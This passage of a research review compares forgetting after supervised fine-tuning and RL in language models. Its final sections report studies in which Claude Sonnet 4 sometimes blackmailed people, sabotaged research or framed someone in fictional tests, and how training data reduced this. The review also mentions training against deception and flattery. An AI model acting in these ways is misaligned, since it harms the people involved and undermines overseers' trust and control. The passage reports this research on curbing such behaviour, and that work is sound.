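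On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, Llama 8B's win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown but was 42.0% after GRPO. The drop after SFT may reflect a change in how the model responds more than a loss of knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that SFT changes a model's outputs quickly but its internal representations slowly, which would explain why a different prompt can sometimes restore a skill that seemed lost.

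### A simulation with one peak or two

Chen and colleagues explain their result with a simulation in which bell curves stand for abilities. The target has 75% of its probability in an old peak at −3 and 25% in a new one at 3.5. Training stops once the learner's overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9. They measure forgetting as the fall in the learner's overlap with the old peak.

A learner with a single peak near the old one must move away from the old peak to reach the new one. In this case, forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak and reverse KL lost 0.70, consistent with the usual intuition that forward KL forgets less because it is mode-covering. A second learner had one peak near the old one and a spare peak at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare peak onto the new one and left the other mostly unchanged, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. Chen and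 colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-peak learner because they already have many abilities.

The simulation is weaker evidence about the direction of KL than it looks. The forward KL learner trained only on samples from the new peak. According to the appendix, the reverse KL learner adapted towards the full mixture, so its target still included the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof, described earlier, relies on the same difference. The forward KL run also used 15 times the learning rate of the reverse KL run, because at the lower rate it failed to learn the new peak. When the new peak was further from the spare one, the reverse KL learner began to forget too.

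The simulation represents old and new abilities as alternative outputs of a single distribution, like two responses to one prompt. The experiments, however, measured forgetting on prompts outside the tuning data, where neither objective specifies what the model should do.

### Fresh data matters more than the penalty

Experiments that changed one part of the training give more direct evidence. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to learning or forgetting, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

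Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE also kept forgetting low. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE learns only from correct responses the model has just written, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. Some of the low forgetting may reflect how little the model learned, as on Countdown. On instruction following, Llama gained about the same with both algorithms but forgot more than twice as much with REINFORCE. Chen and colleagues are right that GRPO's way of normalising rewards isn't necessary for low forgetting, but it may still help.

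They also kept the SFT loss and changed only the source of the responses. "Self-SFT" trained on correct responses from the starting model and caused a lot of forgetting. "Iterative-SFT" generated new responses from the current model at the start of each pass over the data, again keeping only correct ones. It matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy with mild or no forgetting. So a developer may not need RL to avoid forgetting if the training responses are regenerated as the model changes. DAgger also collects new data as the model changes, but an expert provides the labels.

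### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a more general explanation in *RL's Razor*. They argue that, of the many policies that can solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the starting model, whereas SFT moves toward whatever policy its data reflect. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method and no KL penalty. RL again caused much less forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task.

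Researchers studied what predicts forgetting using a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and to identify whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

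The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL from the starting model to the tuned one, measured on the new task. A quadratic fit using this KL had an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL reached 0.93 and total variation distance 0.80, while no measure of changes in weights or internal activations exceeded 0.58. In the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71.

Shenfeld and colleagues then built an ideal SFT dataset for the digit task. For each image, they kept the starting model's preferences among correct labels and removed the incorrect ones. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so in this task SFT itself wasn't the problem.

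Why would RL stay close? Let R be 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, Z the learner's current success rate, and q the distribution of its correct responses. Then

∇E_π[R] = Z · Σ q(y)·∇log π(y)

Apart from the factor Z, this is the SFT gradient on the learner's own correct responses. An RL step on checkable answers is therefore also a gradient step on the forward KL to q, a target that changes with the learner. So describing RL as reverse KL and SFT as forward KL does not explain well how the two methods differ here.

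Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and is wrong otherwise. Filtering out the wrong answers raises these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting policy is 0.92 nats from the starting model in reverse KL, and no other always-correct policy is closer. Training on SFT data that always uses the rarer answer would move the model 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training reaches the closest correct policy under certain conditions, including that each update fits q almost exactly. Ordinary training takes small steps, which Sinha, Elango and Liu showed can favour the more common correct answer. This drift adds little KL, so the distance the theorem predicts can still be roughly right even if the exact endpoint is wrong.

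### Where the distance explanation falls short

Self-SFT is harder to explain with the theory. Its data have the same form as the ideal labels in the digit task, since both keep only the starting model's correct answers. Yet Self-SFT caused a lot of forgetting and moved the model far from its starting point. One likely reason is that five sampled responses per prompt can't represent a distribution over long texts, so the model fits those particular responses and overshoots the ideal target.

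Chen and colleagues also tested the distance explanation directly on their two smallest models. RL always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but KL was a poor guide to which kind of SFT forgot more. For Llama 1B trained on MMLU:

| Training | KL(π_ref‖π) | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| SFT | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which somewhat understates the relationship because it pools tasks with very different amounts of KL. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 0.62, still far from the near-perfect fit in the digit task.

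*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that output KL doesn't fully predict forgetting. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, RL preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities but learned the new task more slowly.

### Negative examples and selective updates

Unlike SFT, RL trains on fresh responses and usually makes bad ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences on the chemistry questions. They used SimPO, a preference-tuning loss, with incorrect responses from another model as the rejected ones.

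| | Learns from correct responses only | Also pushes down incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| Learner's fresh responses | 1–0 Reinforce: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

At the same accuracy, both methods with fresh responses also stayed closer to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues present this as evidence against the explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They describe that explanation as learning from negative examples.

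The June 2026 version of Lai and colleagues' paper gives a somewhat different explanation. GRPO compares several responses to each prompt, and if all earn the same reward, the prompt produces no update. SFT keeps training the model towards the reference answer even when the model already answers well or has no realistic chance of learning the task. Lai and colleagues think these unnecessary updates damage the model's earlier abilities.

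One study trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best score by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. But SFT used ten times GRPO's learning rate, which could explain part of the gap. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that forgetting depends on the learning rate even when a model has enough capacity and rehearses old data. GRPO also learned much less on one medical image task, where it scored 41.3% and SFT scored 62.2%.

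Two of the paper's results fit poorly with selective updates. Removing prompts the model can't solve raised average forgetting from 2.3 to 4.5 points, though it should have made little difference if those prompts contributed almost nothing. And ReMax, another RL method that learns from fresh responses, lost 12.1 points on a general knowledge benchmark when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but gained a point without that instruction. So learning from fresh responses doesn't guarantee that the model keeps every old ability.

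Lai and colleagues also found that removing the KL penalty barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks. But training became unstable and needed restarts. With step-by-step prompts, accuracy on a test of whether the model imagines objects in images fell to 12.4 points below the starting model's. The penalty may not be the main protection against forgetting, but dropping it could still harm performance in ways the average doesn't show.

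*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proposes another reason for SFT's forgetting. In a simple classifier, SFT on correct demonstrations still caused forgetting because the classifier also learned their style, which shifted its boundary between meanings. A reward for correctness is the same for every style of correct answer, so RL avoids this problem under idealised conditions. The result covers only one-token outputs, but the explanation fits the case of SFT on another model's responses, which contain that model's style as well as its answers.

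### From checkable answers to preferences

All these RL experiments used rewards that a program can check. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models lost a negligible amount of instruction-following ability after further RL. Applying the findings to preference tuning requires several more assumptions.

A checkable reward creates no pressure to change the model further once its answers are right. If the starting model is right 40% of the time, a policy that is always right can be only 0.92 nats from it. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, so tuning can nearly always raise the score further. If the top-scoring response has a reference probability of one in a million, a policy that always writes it is 13.8 nats from the starting model. Preference tuning therefore needs a penalty or an early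 stop to stay close, and the experiments without a penalty don't show that it can stay close with neither.

The data must also come from the current version of the model, as it does in online RLHF but not in offline DPO. SimPO's forgetting suggests a risk for offline preference tuning, although its preference pairs came from other models. Pairs from the starting model might do better, but Self-SFT shows that even those can become outdated as the learner changes. The reward model must also score the learner's new responses sensibly, or on-policy training will reinforce mistakes.

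Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers did report forgetting after RL on human preferences, so checkable tasks may give too favourable a picture.

In an older study of preference tuning, Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and to follow instructions, then tested them on less familiar inputs such as news articles. RLHF generalised better than SFT, especially when the new inputs were very different from the training data, but it produced less varied responses. They tested whether a newly learned skill transfers, whereas the forgetting experiments measure whether older skills survive. Their results also show that a model can give less varied responses to each prompt without performing worse on unfamiliar prompts. The models were small by current standards, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

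### What the training data teach

Staying close to the starting model also preserves its faults. To correct a fault on prompts that training didn't cover, developers need the model's behaviour on those prompts to change in the right way, and neither direction of KL specifies what that change should be.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests where doing so would serve its goal. The researchers fine-tuned it on several datasets and measured how often it took such actions:

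| Training data | Size, in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

All the fine-tuned models were trained with the SFT loss, so the direction of the KL can't explain the differences between them. The advice data were the least like the tests, because in them a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, whereas in the tests Claude had to act. Yet training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour.

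The responses mattered more than the prompts. To write the advice data, Claude drafted an answer and then revised it using Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without the revision, harmful actions occurred 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training.

The results from Kutasov and colleagues complicate the case for on-policy data. For the test-like dilemmas, they got the better responses by adding instructions about values to the prompt, then removing those instructions before training. Training on these responses worked better than training on the model's ordinary ones, even though they were less typical of the model. Chen and colleagues wanted to preserve old behaviour, which favours text the model would already write, whereas Kutasov and colleagues wanted to change it, and a model's usual responses contain less of the reasoning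 it needs to learn. Kutasov and colleagues also report similar effects from using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards.

Anthropic's team didn't measure how far each dataset moved the model, so distance could still have contributed. The tests also cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents could help too. They trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later RL.

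Training on scenarios similar to the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

Training on better data doesn't always generalise. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more success with ten specific faults, including deception and flattery. AI agents designed training methods and data to reduce each fault, and the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on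 models up to 4.7 times larger. Those faults already had public benchmarks to train against, which is a considerable advantage over trying to shape a model's whole character.
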